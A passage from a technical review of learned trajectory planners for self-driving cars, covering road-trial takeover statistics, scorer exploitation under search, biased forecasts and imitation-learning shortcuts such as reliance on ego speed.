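The road trial covered 536 miles. A safety driver took over when the car's behaviour seemed unsafe. Tomov and colleagues report miles per event for each category, so dividing 536 by each figure gives the number of takeovers in that category.

| Measure | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
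| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| All safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| Car-following takeovers | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Cut-in takeovers | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Traffic-light takeovers | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | None in 115.8 | 5.85 | 2.84 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.05 | 2.42 |

Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about "2 orders of magnitude" safer than DriveIRL. That fits the car-following failures, where DriveIRL had one every 2.57 miles and TreeIRL had none in 268.4 miles. But across all safety takeovers, TreeIRL drove about 12 times as far between takeovers. The car-following result is also uncertain, because a planner that failed once every 90 miles would still have about a 5% chance of driving 268 miles without a failure.

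The categories also cover all of DriveIRL's 45 takeovers but only 4 of TreeIRL's 15. TreeIRL evidently fixed most of the problems that made safety drivers take over from DriveIRL, but the published breakdown does not give the causes of the other 11 TreeIRL takeovers.

TreeIRL's lead over the search on its own is based on 15 takeovers for each planner. If the two planners were equally likely to need a takeover on any given mile, about 21 of the 30 would have happened during TreeIRL's much longer mileage. A difference this large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred, so the learned scorer probably helped. The earlier road trial of DriveIRL was too short to add much evidence. Phan-Minh and colleagues report two takeovers for undesired behaviour in 8.8 autonomous miles without the filter and none in 6.9 miles with it, excluding areas where the operator had to take over anyway.

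Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement. Tomov and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the interventions and found that a substantial number of cases would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers still reflect how safe a passenger would feel. That is reasonable, but it means the takeover figure partly measures comfort.

The takeovers affect the comfort results too, because they often involve sudden braking. Tomov and colleagues say that TreeIRL did better on the road on every measure, but their data contain exceptions. An automatic classifier of the car's motion found one instance of mildly uncomfortable braking in DriveIRL's 64.3 miles, against one every 15.8 miles for TreeIRL. The same classifier found harsh braking less often with TreeIRL, once every 9.59 miles against once every 4.29 for DriveIRL.

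All four planners controlled only the car's speed along the centre of its lane. Tomov and colleagues left lane changes and sideways shifts within the lane to future work. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether learned scoring works for deciding when to overtake or how much room to give a cyclist.

Simulation did not predict how much the planners would differ on the road. In 717 simulated drives run with the car's complete software before the trial, TreeIRL had a front-collision rate of 0.03 and DriveIRL 0.05. That measure alone would have suggested a modest difference.

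### What limits the choice

A scorer can only choose from the candidates it receives. In 2022, Phan-Minh and colleagues tested whether the candidates were varied enough by finding the one closest to each human trajectory. These closest candidates had an average error of 0.31, on a measure that combines distance in metres with heading, against 1.22 for the candidates that the network picked. They concluded that the list was varied enough. But even the closest candidates had a comfort score of only 0.880, compared with 0.962 for the human. An average over ordinary driving can also hide rare scenes with no good candidate, which Tomov and colleagues later identified as the problem.

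Filtering makes a shortage of candidates worse. On 3,000 test scenarios in the 2022 study, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and tailgating from 0.017 to 0.006, while comfort fell only from 0.830 to 0.815. On the road, it nearly eliminated car-following takeovers, but reports of slow driving became twice as frequent and reports of discomfort also increased. Tomov and colleagues suggest that filtering left too little variety among the candidates. In the earlier example of a car cutting in 8 metres ahead, the network could have only firm braking to choose from, even if its training led it to score gentle braking higher.

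Another option is to check the trajectory after the learned planner has chosen it. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) added a rule-based fallback to a planner trained by imitation on 300 hours of driving. If the chosen trajectory fails the checks, the fallback replaces it with one from a set of simple lane-following trajectories. They report 95% fewer collisions than with the learned planner alone, and they drove the system in downtown San Francisco. The percentage is not comparable with DriveIRL's because the underlying planners differ. Whenever the fallback acts, the system loses the learned preference for a comfortable ride, whereas DriveIRL's network still ranks the trajectories that pass its filter.

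A planner that generates good candidate trajectories also needs a scorer that can identify them. *DriveReward* (2026) describes a vision-language model that scores trajectories. Its developers used it to choose among four candidates from an existing planner. Always choosing the best candidate would have improved the benchmark result by 3.0%, but the model's choices improved it by only 0.22%.

Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, focus instead on generating candidate trajectories. Their program starts with a planner's proposals and repeatedly searches for new trajectories that the learned scorer rates higher. They report better benchmark results for seven planners without retraining any of them. This approach depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy.

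The score also assumes that the car will follow the chosen trajectory. Motional first ran the search's output through Lab2Car, a program that adjusts trajectories to suit the vehicle and takes 73 milliseconds on average. The search ran faster than that, and each run assumed the car had already carried out the previous command. Tomov and colleagues suspect that repeated commands to brake slightly harder added up until the command reaching Lab2Car was for a sudden stop. They switched the search and TreeIRL to a lighter smoothing program but kept Lab2Car for DriveIRL, which performed better with it. The systems in the road trial therefore differ in more than their scorers and sources of candidates.

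*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts published driving models to real vehicles, reports a larger gap between planned and executed motion. Further training with a reward for the planned trajectory gave the best open-loop score but the lowest closed-loop success rate, at 78.1%. The success rate was 94.4% when the reward was based on how the vehicle carried out the plan.

### Other learned costs

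Baidu tested a learned reward on the road before Motional did, and over a much greater distance. Fan and colleagues trained the reward for the Apollo platform on more than 1,000 hours of expert driving. They compared each human trajectory with random alternatives in the same scene, assuming that the human's would usually rank near the top. Comparing within a scene prevents differences between scenes, such as motorway and city driving, from distorting the weights. Their case study, like Motional's trials, concerns speed along a given path.

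Fan and colleagues report more than 25,000 miles of road driving between April and July 2018 and call the performance good, but they don't say how often a human driver took over. In more than 3,400 simulated cases, their reward kept forward acceleration and braking within the limit 99.33% of the time, compared with 86.80% for an alternative that learned to distinguish human from random trajectories without comparing them scene by scene. Neither had a collision, so the test could not show which was safer.

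Uber's Neural Motion Planner gives the scorer more information about bad trajectories. In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) trained a network to assign a cost to every location around the car at each half-second over the next three seconds. A trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs along its route. Their maximum-margin loss requires the human's trajectory to have a lower cost than each alternative, by a margin that increases with the distance between the two and increases further if the alternative collides or breaks a traffic rule. The loss therefore treats a crash as a worse mistake than a slightly different line through a bend, while Motional's label doesn't distinguish between them.

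In an open-loop test on recorded driving, 0.78% of the planner's trajectories led to a collision within three seconds, compared with 1.40% without the extra margin for collisions and broken rules. A planner trained only by imitation ended closer to the human on average, at 1.92 metres against 2.35, but collided in 1.72% of cases. Zeng and colleagues do not report a road test. Their cost function is a sum over locations, so it can't penalise jerk, and the program that generates the candidate trajectories has to provide smooth ones.

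Aurora uses the maximum-entropy approach in self-driving trucks. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024), a post on the company's website, describes a system that proposes many possible behaviours and ranks them with a reward learned from expert drivers. Engineers add fixed rules, such as never leaving the roadway, and rules for rare events, such as vehicles driving the wrong way on a motorway. Bagnell explains that expert drivers may never have met such events and may handle them badly. Staff also label simulated situations for which no useful human example exists. The post gives no figures on driving performance, so readers can't judge from it how well the method works.

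*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) still uses the nearest candidate as a training label, here for small vehicles that travel next to each other. It returns to a linear cost and keeps every weight at or above zero. An unrepresentative set of candidates can therefore reduce the penalty for a fault to zero, but cannot turn that penalty into a reward.

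## How choosing the best-scoring trajectory exploits scoring errors

A planner that always chooses the candidate trajectory with the highest learned score tends to choose one whose score is too high. This can happen through selection alone. Each score is the trajectory's true quality plus an error, so choosing the highest score favours both good driving and large positive errors.

Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the score then overrates the winner by about 1.5σ among 10 candidates, 2.5σ among 100 and 3.2σ among 1,000, even though it doesn't overrate a randomly chosen candidate on average. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this the winner's curse, or optimizer's curse, and notes that it can affect even a model that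 is highly accurate on its training data.

Overrating the winner does not by itself make the driving worse. When all the candidates are equally good, the planner loses nothing whichever one it chooses. If their quality also follows a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ as the errors, the winner among 100 scores about 3.5σ above the average candidate, and half of that gap is a real difference in quality. More candidates then still lead to better driving, but the driving improves only half as much as the winning score.

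Searching becomes harmful when the errors are larger for some kinds of trajectory than for others. A learned scorer is trained mostly on ordinary driving, so its errors are likely to be largest on trajectories that no human would drive. Suppose 100 ordinary candidates have a true quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the best of them scores about 2.5. The planner also considers some odd candidates with a true quality of −3 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. Each odd candidate has about a 3% chance of scoring above 2.5. The chance that at least one does is about 29% with ten odd candidates and about 97% with 100. A safety filter helps only if its rules cover what is wrong with the odd candidates.

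### Searching harder against a learned score

Xu and colleagues measured the effect on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. Their search samples 64 variations of the acceleration and turning in a planner's chosen trajectory, keeps the eight that score highest, and samples again around those. They ran it on a planner called DrivoR with three learned scorers, and also used the scorers to choose among DrivoR's original candidates without further search. They report results in EPDMS, a rule-based NAVSIM score where higher is better.

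| Scorer | Choosing among DrivoR's candidates | Searching for new trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR's own | 54.6 | 56.3 |
| GTRS-A | 38.2 | 24.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 39.0 | 40.1 |

Searching for new trajectories with the GTRS-A scorer more than halved DrivoR's result. Choosing among the existing candidates with that scorer had already lowered the result by 16.4 points, and the search lowered it by another 13.5. Scoring with SparseDriveV2 also lowered DrivoR's result, but searching lowered it no more than choosing among the existing candidates did, possibly because the search stays close to the trajectory DrivoR had picked, while choosing with a poor scorer can select any candidate.

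Xu and colleagues suggest that the scorers differ because of their training. GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2 learned to score a fixed list of precomputed trajectories, so they had no feedback on any others. DrivoR's scorer learned from new trajectories that a network generated for each scene. A test on Hydra-MDP, a planner that uses the same fixed list as GTRS-A, fits this explanation. The GTRS-A scorer nearly matched Hydra-MDP's original result when it chose from the list (40.3 against 40.9) but did worse when it searched beyond the list (38.1).

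DrivoR's scorer has exploitable errors too. When Xu and colleagues used it to improve another planner, iPad, the planner's EPDMS peaked after five rounds of search and then declined. Across three planners, between 21% and 35% of scenarios on the harder NAVSIM test scored lower with the search than without it, even though the average improved. All these comparisons use the rule-based EPDMS as a stand-in for true quality, so they show how badly the search exploits the learned score by that measure, but not how a car would drive on the road.

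In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested simulated robots instead of cars. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their planner used the simulator to work out the result of each action, so only the score could be wrong. In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer. A policy cloned from demonstrations opened it in all 10 runs. The planner started from that policy and searched for actions that did better on a score learned from 300 human comparisons between pairs of clips. Under hard search, it failed in all 20 runs. With the true reward as the score, the same search succeeded every time.

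The failed scorer had agreed with 97% of the human comparisons held back for testing. Such tests use recorded clips, which often differ clearly, while a planner has to rank many slight variations on one plan. Another scorer for the drawer task was 88% accurate on held-back comparisons, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own proposals. In the window-opening task, though, searching raised the true return however many comparisons the scorer had learned from.

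### Too few bad examples

Recordings of careful driving contain hardly any crashes, so developers training a cost function have to get bad trajectories elsewhere. Random trajectories are simple to generate, but most are too easy to distinguish from good driving. A trajectory that leaves the road doesn't help the scorer learn whether a one-second gap is worse than a two-second gap. Slight changes to the human's trajectory are more informative, but many of them are also good driving. Labeling them all as mistakes trains the scorer to prefer one arbitrary line through a bend. Uber's extra margin for collisions accounts for the severity of mistakes, but it works only for faults that a program can detect.

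Adversarial methods take their bad examples from the policy being trained. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's driving from human recordings, and the policy receives more reward when the discriminator rates its driving as more likely to be human. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses the discriminator only to train the policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is also designed to recover a reward function that engineers can reuse.

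The discriminator's reward changes as the policy trains. Suppose human drivers keep a long gap 80% of the time and tailgate the other 20%. With a perfectly trained discriminator, AIRL's reward for each choice is the logarithm of the ratio of how often humans make that choice to how often the policy does.

| Policy keeps a long gap | Reward for a long gap | Reward for tailgating |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.98 | −1.25 |
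| 80% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 95% of the time | −0.17 | 1.39 |

A car optimised for the reward in the last row, with that reward held fixed, would always tailgate, while one optimised for the reward in the first row would never tailgate.

AIRL addresses this by building the discriminator from a learned reward f and the policy's probability π of taking the action. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from a human as D = exp f / (exp f + π). In this example, f settles at the logarithm of the human's probabilities, which is −0.22 for the long gap and −1.61 for tailgating, regardless of the policy. This result assumes unlimited data on both choices, but a policy that has learned to avoid crashes stops producing examples of them, so f may become unreliable for trajectories that a later search could reach.

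*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a driver model trained with AIRL that controls every car in a simulated scene. The simulated cars had realistic speeds and accelerations, and cut corners as people do. This is evidence that AIRL can reproduce human driving, but the model was used to predict traffic, so the result doesn't show whether a planner could safely optimise the learned reward. In interactive traffic, developers have added hand-written rewards to stabilise AIRL's training.

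### Forecasts that expect others to give way

Even with a correct cost function, a planner can pick a bad trajectory if its forecast is too optimistic. Some planners, including the one built by Huang and colleagues, forecast other road users' behavior separately for each candidate trajectory. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), from Waymo, frames this forecast as the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" This helps because a planner that ignores its own influence may wait a long time for a gap that would have opened once it started to merge.

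Recordings show which actions and responses occur together, but not whether one caused the other. Suppose that the other driver gave way in half of the recorded encounters at a junction. Drivers pulled out briskly in 80% of the encounters where the other car was giving way, and in 10% of those where it wasn't. They pulled out because the other car was already slowing down. Among the encounters where someone pulled out briskly, the other car therefore gave way 89% of the time. A network trained on these recordings would predict an 89% chance that the other car gives way if the planner pulls out briskly. But if the planner does so every time, and the other drivers don't react to it, they will give way only 50% of the time.

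In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) demonstrate the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is travelling at 8 m/s and the robot car at 5 m/s, so the human would normally go first. The robot car plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, so it would reach the crossing point at almost the same time as the human. In forecasts conditioned on this plan, the human always gives way and the cars never collide. Tang and colleagues then ran 10,000 trials in which the robot car carried out the plan whatever the human did. The human sometimes failed to give way, and otherwise braked much later than forecast.

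The conditional forecast describes a driver who knows the robot car's plan in advance, but a real driver can react only to what the car has done so far. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend predicting behaviour under an intervention, which means forcing the robot car to follow the plan without treating the plan as a clue to what the human is already doing. A conditional model will still score better on standard accuracy tests, because it uses the clues that each driver's later actions in the recordings contain about the other driver's earlier ones.

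A separate test checks whether the later part of the robot car's plan affects the forecast of what other road users do earlier. It shouldn't, because nobody can react to an action that hasn't happened yet. Trajectron++, a published forecasting network, failed this test on a public driving dataset.

Some planners assume from the start that human drivers know the robot car's plan in advance. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) uses IRL to learn human drivers' cost functions, and models each driver as choosing the best response to the robot car's whole planned sequence of actions. Replanning at every step limits the harm, because the forecast changes once the human visibly fails to slow down, but by then the car may be too close to stop. These designs suggest that such planners expect too much yielding, though this is an inference and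 not a measured result. Huang and colleagues report that conditional forecasts improved both prediction and planning, but they measured similarity to recorded driving, which favours conditional forecasts for the reason Tang and colleagues give.

More recordings of the same kind won't show how other road users would have reacted to a different action. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes this point about predictive models in general. *BranchDrive* (2026) instead provides data in which each scene has a fixed set of alternative actions for the car and an observed outcome for each action.

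Forecasts can also be optimistic because the training data contain few accidents. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests this on networks that take a camera image and a planned trajectory and generate a video of what happens next. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave two existing networks, Vista and GEM, images from 100 real accidents, taken half a second before impact, along with the path the car followed. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the other videos, the car often left its planned path or the vehicle ahead kept pace with it, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

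A third network, trained on a mixture of ordinary driving and accident videos, generated a collision in 86% of cases. Some of the gap may come from familiarity, because its training videos and the test came from the same dashcam collection. But its output still depended on what the clip showed. On uneventful clips from that collection, it generated a collision 8% of the time, against 2% for the other two networks.

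The optimism also affected which trajectory a planner would choose. The researchers took 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two planners disagreed and only one succeeded. They generated a video of each trajectory, scored the videos with the same reward, and chose the trajectory with the higher score. The chosen trajectories averaged 0.637 on the benchmark's score with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the new network's. Always choosing the better trajectory would have averaged 0.959. The researchers also recorded a research van approaching a pedestrian dummy as it crossed the road. At the 30 moments tested after the dummy had begun to cross, braking scored higher every time with the new network's videos, but only nine times with Vista's. The new network's videos also led to braking too early at three of the 30 moments tested before the crossing. The van test was small, with six trials and only two options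 at each moment, and a human drove the van throughout.

### Learned rewards in place of rules

Reinforcement learning can also exploit scoring errors during training, because it favours driving whose score is too high, just as a planner's search does. Rule-based rewards need accurate positions for every vehicle and road edge. Most recordings lack these, so developers have begun to train networks that estimate the reward from camera images.

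*DriveReward*, from Tsinghua University and Xiaomi's car division, describes such a network, with about a billion parameters. For each recorded scene, the researchers collected the human's trajectory, other trajectories from a stored bank of motions, and the output of existing planners. The last two sources supply examples of bad driving, which the recordings lack. Rules then scored every trajectory for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort and whether it followed the route instruction. A larger vision-language model judged whether each trajectory ran a red light or crossed a solid line. The network learned to write a short explanation and then give all seven scores. The paper gives the dataset size as 200,000 samples in one place and 300,000 in another.

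On 5,000 test samples, the network was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about staying on the road 81.2% of the time. It therefore misjudged roughly one trajectory in five on each of the two scores that can reduce the total reward to zero.

The developers then used the reward to train a driving policy that had first learned by imitation. They tested the policy in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a driving-simulator benchmark.

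| Training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Learned reward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Rule-computed reward | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rule-computed reward plus learned scores for legality and route instructions | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The learned reward produced about three quarters of the improvement that the rules did, even though its training data came from a different dataset. The remaining gap of 3.6 points could come from exploitation or from noisier feedback, and the final scores don't show which. An engineer could find out by tracking both rewards during training. If the planner were exploiting the learned reward, that reward would keep rising while the rule-computed one levelled off or fell.

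Comfort fell sharply under every reward, and most under the one that gave the highest driving score. A likely cause is that the reward's comfort test is lenient. Nearly every trajectory in the dataset gets full marks on it, so a policy can become much rougher by Bench2Drive's standard and lose little reward. Errors in the learned reward can't be the main cause, because the rule-computed reward lowered comfort even more.

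The results of using the network to choose among four candidates suggest selection error more clearly. The network's choices raised the progress score from 84.4 to 87.1, but lowered the collision score from 98.4 to 98.0 and the time-to-collision score from 95.2 to 94.1. This tradeoff was avoidable, because the best available candidates averaged 87.9 on progress and also scored higher on both safety measures. The network apparently scored some of the faster, riskier trajectories too highly, although the differences are small.

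### Limiting exploitation

A common safeguard is to train several scorers separately, as an ensemble, and subtract a penalty from their average score when they disagree. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, this raised the true return under hard search from 504 to 801 when the scorers had learned from 500 synthetic comparisons, still below the 898 that the cloned policy earned alone. With the human comparisons, the ensemble raised the return only from 216 to 261. Scorers that learn from the same labels share many of their mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

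Pessimistic scoring gives each trajectory the lowest score it gets under any reward function that remains plausible. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes this for cases where the designer's stated reward may be wrong. In the earlier junction example, the lowest score under the two sets of weights that fitted the human's choices was −0.2 for going and −0.05 for creeping, so a pessimistic planner creeps. In one version of the method, an agent that is very uncertain about the reward tries to stay where it is, which may suit a warehouse robot but not a car on a motorway.

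Driving simulation gives some support for pessimism about what other road users will do. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares two ways of ranking candidates in a toy driving problem with a car ahead. Ranking each candidate by its best predicted future succeeded in 69% of runs and caused collisions with the car ahead, while ranking by the worst predicted future succeeded in every run. The problem is too simple to show how often ranking by the worst future would leave a car stuck in dense traffic.

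A planner can also limit its exploitation of scoring errors by choosing at random among the top k of its N candidates instead of always taking the best one. Bakshi and Bose showed that, whatever the shape of the errors, the scores then overstate the planner's expected gain over a random choice from all N by at most σ√(N/k − 1), where σ is the spread of the errors across the candidates. This limit is about 16σ for the single best of 256 candidates and 1.7σ for a random choice among the best 64. The 16σ case arises when the scorer badly overrates one candidate and makes nearly the same error on all the others. With independent normal errors, the average overstatement for the best of 256 would be only about 2.8σ.

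They then set the strength of the search by checking how well the scorer ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. On the drawer and a plate-sliding task, this kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. In most of these tests, the correct ranking came from the true reward, which a real robot wouldn't have. When the same person ranked the pairs and supplied the comparisons used to train the scorer, the check was too lenient, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs.

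On the driving benchmark, Xu and colleagues penalised trajectories that strayed from the planner's original choice. Removing that penalty lowered iPad's result from 48.5 to 44.4. For the two weaker scorers, GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2, they also stopped the search when the scorer's confidence dropped, and accepted a new trajectory only if the original planner's scorer preferred it too. This raised DrivoR's result from 24.7 to 54.2 with GTRS-A, and from 40.1 to 54.8 with SparseDriveV2. The safeguards prevented the damage, but the search gained almost nothing over DrivoR's original 54.6.

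Labelling the trajectories that a planner exploits corrects the scorer where it is wrong. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons on the planner's own trajectories, and the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, above that of the cloned policy. DriveReward's training data also include planner output, but the published comparisons don't isolate its effect. These cases are harder to find on a road than in a simulator, because someone has to notice that a high-scoring trajectory was bad. The corrected scorer may also need new labels, since a planner that searches against it can find different errors.

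## Shortcuts that imitation-trained planners learn

Imitation learning optimises an imitation loss rather than a driving reward. This loss measures how far the planner's output is from what the human did. The planner can lower it by using anything in the input that predicts the human's driving, including things that would be a poor reason to drive that way. The most common example is the car's own recent motion. Developers have also accidentally created such clues by altering training images.

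### When the past predicts the future

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording stores an action ten times a second. The driver stays still for 299 of the 300 recorded actions and pulls away at the last one, when the light has turned green. A planner that follows the rule "if the car is stopped, stay stopped" matches the human 99.7% of the time without using the light. Once the car is moving, its speed already shows that the driver decided to go, so the light adds little. The light matters mainly at the moment of starting, which is one example in 300, and the correct action there depends on a few pixels.

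On the road, a planner with this rule stops at its first red light and doesn't start again when the light turns green. In the recording, the driver's speed and next action were correlated because both depended on the light. The speed did not cause the action, so the planner can't rely on it when it has to make the decision itself.

A planner can fail to stop in the same way. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner developed at Waymo that receives the car's recent path as an input. In recordings, a driver about to halt at a stop sign has usually already started slowing down, so the network can learn to continue braking that appears in the recent path instead of responding to the sign. When the network drives, the recent path comes from its own driving and contains no braking to continue, so the car goes through the stop sign.

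Researchers have several names for this fault. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls it causal misidentification, because the network relies on something that accompanies the human's action but doesn't cause it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common version, the copycat problem, in which the network repeats the previous action.

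*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports the traffic-light version of this shortcut in a driving simulator and calls it the inertia problem. The networks stopped too often and had trouble restarting. Bad demonstrations can't explain the fault, because the demonstrator was a program that obeyed the traffic rules and had full information about the scene. Beyond a certain amount, more training data helped less and could even worsen performance in unfamiliar surroundings. Codevilla and colleagues think this happens because extra recordings mostly add more ordinary driving, which strengthens the misleading pattern.

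Open-loop tests often miss these faults because every test moment starts from the human driver's speed and recent path. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that affected networks have low error on recordings but perform badly when they take control.

### How small errors grow

Even without a misleading clue, a network can fail through covariate shift, in which its small errors add up and take the car into situations that are rare in the training data. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the position of its human drivers typically varied around the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If a network trained on such driving points the car half a degree too far left at 20 metres per second, the car drifts left by about 17 centimetres every second, or about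 half a metre in three seconds. If the human positions are normally distributed, only about one recorded moment in eighty is that far from the centre on either side.

The few examples that exist may be misleading. A human driver half a metre to the left may be starting a lane change or passing a parked van, so the recorded action could be to move further left. A network that extrapolates its recent path has another problem, because that path now points out of the lane.

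Bansal and colleagues found that pure imitation was not enough even with 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. Their network got stuck behind or hit parked cars on narrow streets when it could have steered around them. Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* that, in their experience, ten times as much data did not stop a cloned policy from drifting. More recordings of careful driving add few examples of how to recover.

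### Good benchmark results without cameras

Two studies in 2023 showed that a planner can score well on a popular open-loop test using little more than the car's own motion. The test uses the nuScenes dataset, which contains about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers commonly rank planners by L2 error, the average distance between the planned position and the human driver's position over the next three seconds.

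In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network at Baidu without camera or lidar input. Its 21 input numbers encoded the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average L2 error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, an established planner that uses cameras.

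The command gave the network some information about the answer, because it was set to "left" or "right" whenever the human moved more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds. But VAD received the same kind of command, and the small network's error was still only 0.35 metres without a command. Its collision rate was 0.19%, against 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and present the result as a criticism of the test.

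In the NVIDIA study *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) investigated why this works. "Ego status" is information about the car's own motion, such as its speed, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction it points). The researchers found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually close to what the human did. They also measured how often planned trajectories crossed the edge of the road, which the usual scores don't include.

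| Planner and inputs | Average L2 error | Collision rate | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network, ego status but no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
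| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| The same VAD with its speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Going straight at the current speed gives a lower L2 error than either camera-based planner does without ego status. The result with blank images is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because VAD's L2 error rose by only 9 centimetres even though it could no longer detect any vehicles or road markings. The zero-speed result is harder to interpret, because even a planner that uses its cameras properly needs to know how fast the car is going.

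The table also shows that the road-edge measure has a loophole. VAD got its best result on this measure when its speed input was zero, because it then planned to stay almost still.

Developers who select planners by these scores can choose worse ones. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to also recognise the road layout, road-edge crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, so a developer using L2 error alone would have rejected the change. UniAD has an optional final step that adjusts its trajectory to avoid other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it included nothing to keep the car on the road.

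In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the dependence through the design of their planner, AdaptiveAD. One branch interprets the scene without ego status, another uses ego status, and a further network combines the two. The researchers compared AdaptiveAD with their own version of VAD by giving both planners false speeds.

| Test | VAD, true speed | VAD, speed set to zero | AdaptiveAD, true speed | AdaptiveAD, speed set to zero |
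|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, average L2 error | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 0.47 m | 4.08 m |
| NAVSIM driving score | 81.2 | 51.5 | 86.4 | 61.4 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 44.35 | 14.63 | 49.47 | 19.91 |

Setting the speed input to zero raised VAD's L2 error by over 800% and AdaptiveAD's by about 770%, so AdaptiveAD was nearly as sensitive relative to its normal error. Its advantage was clearer when the input was set to an unrealistic 100 metres per second, which raised VAD's error to 14.93 metres and AdaptiveAD's to 5.06. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive with the speed input at zero, AdaptiveAD kept 40% of its normal score and VAD kept 33%. Separating the inputs therefore helped somewhat, but AdaptiveAD still depended heavily on its speed input.

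### Hiding the past and adding mistakes

A simpler way to stop a network from copying the car's past motion is to hide that motion during some of its training. Bansal and colleagues removed the recent path from half of their training examples and left only the car's current position. Those examples don't show that the human was already braking for the stop sign, so the network has to learn from the sign. This technique is a form of dropout.

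Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image. This encourages it to pick up visual signs of how fast a car should be going, such as a traffic light or clear road ahead. Even with this change, the network completed only 10.3% of its route on average in an unfamiliar simulated town, in a later comparison reported by Popov and colleagues. The comparison doesn't show how much of that failure was due to inertia.

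Other researchers try to identify the misleading inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting conditions to find which inputs don't influence the expert, then hide those inputs from the network. They tested this on a simulated balancing pole and a simulated robot arm, but not on driving. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the network towards the parts of the image that matter.

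To deal with drift, Bansal and colleagues added artificial mistakes to the recordings. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees there, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point. The second half of the curve is an example of how to steer back to the recorded path. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the network would not learn to swerve off the path.

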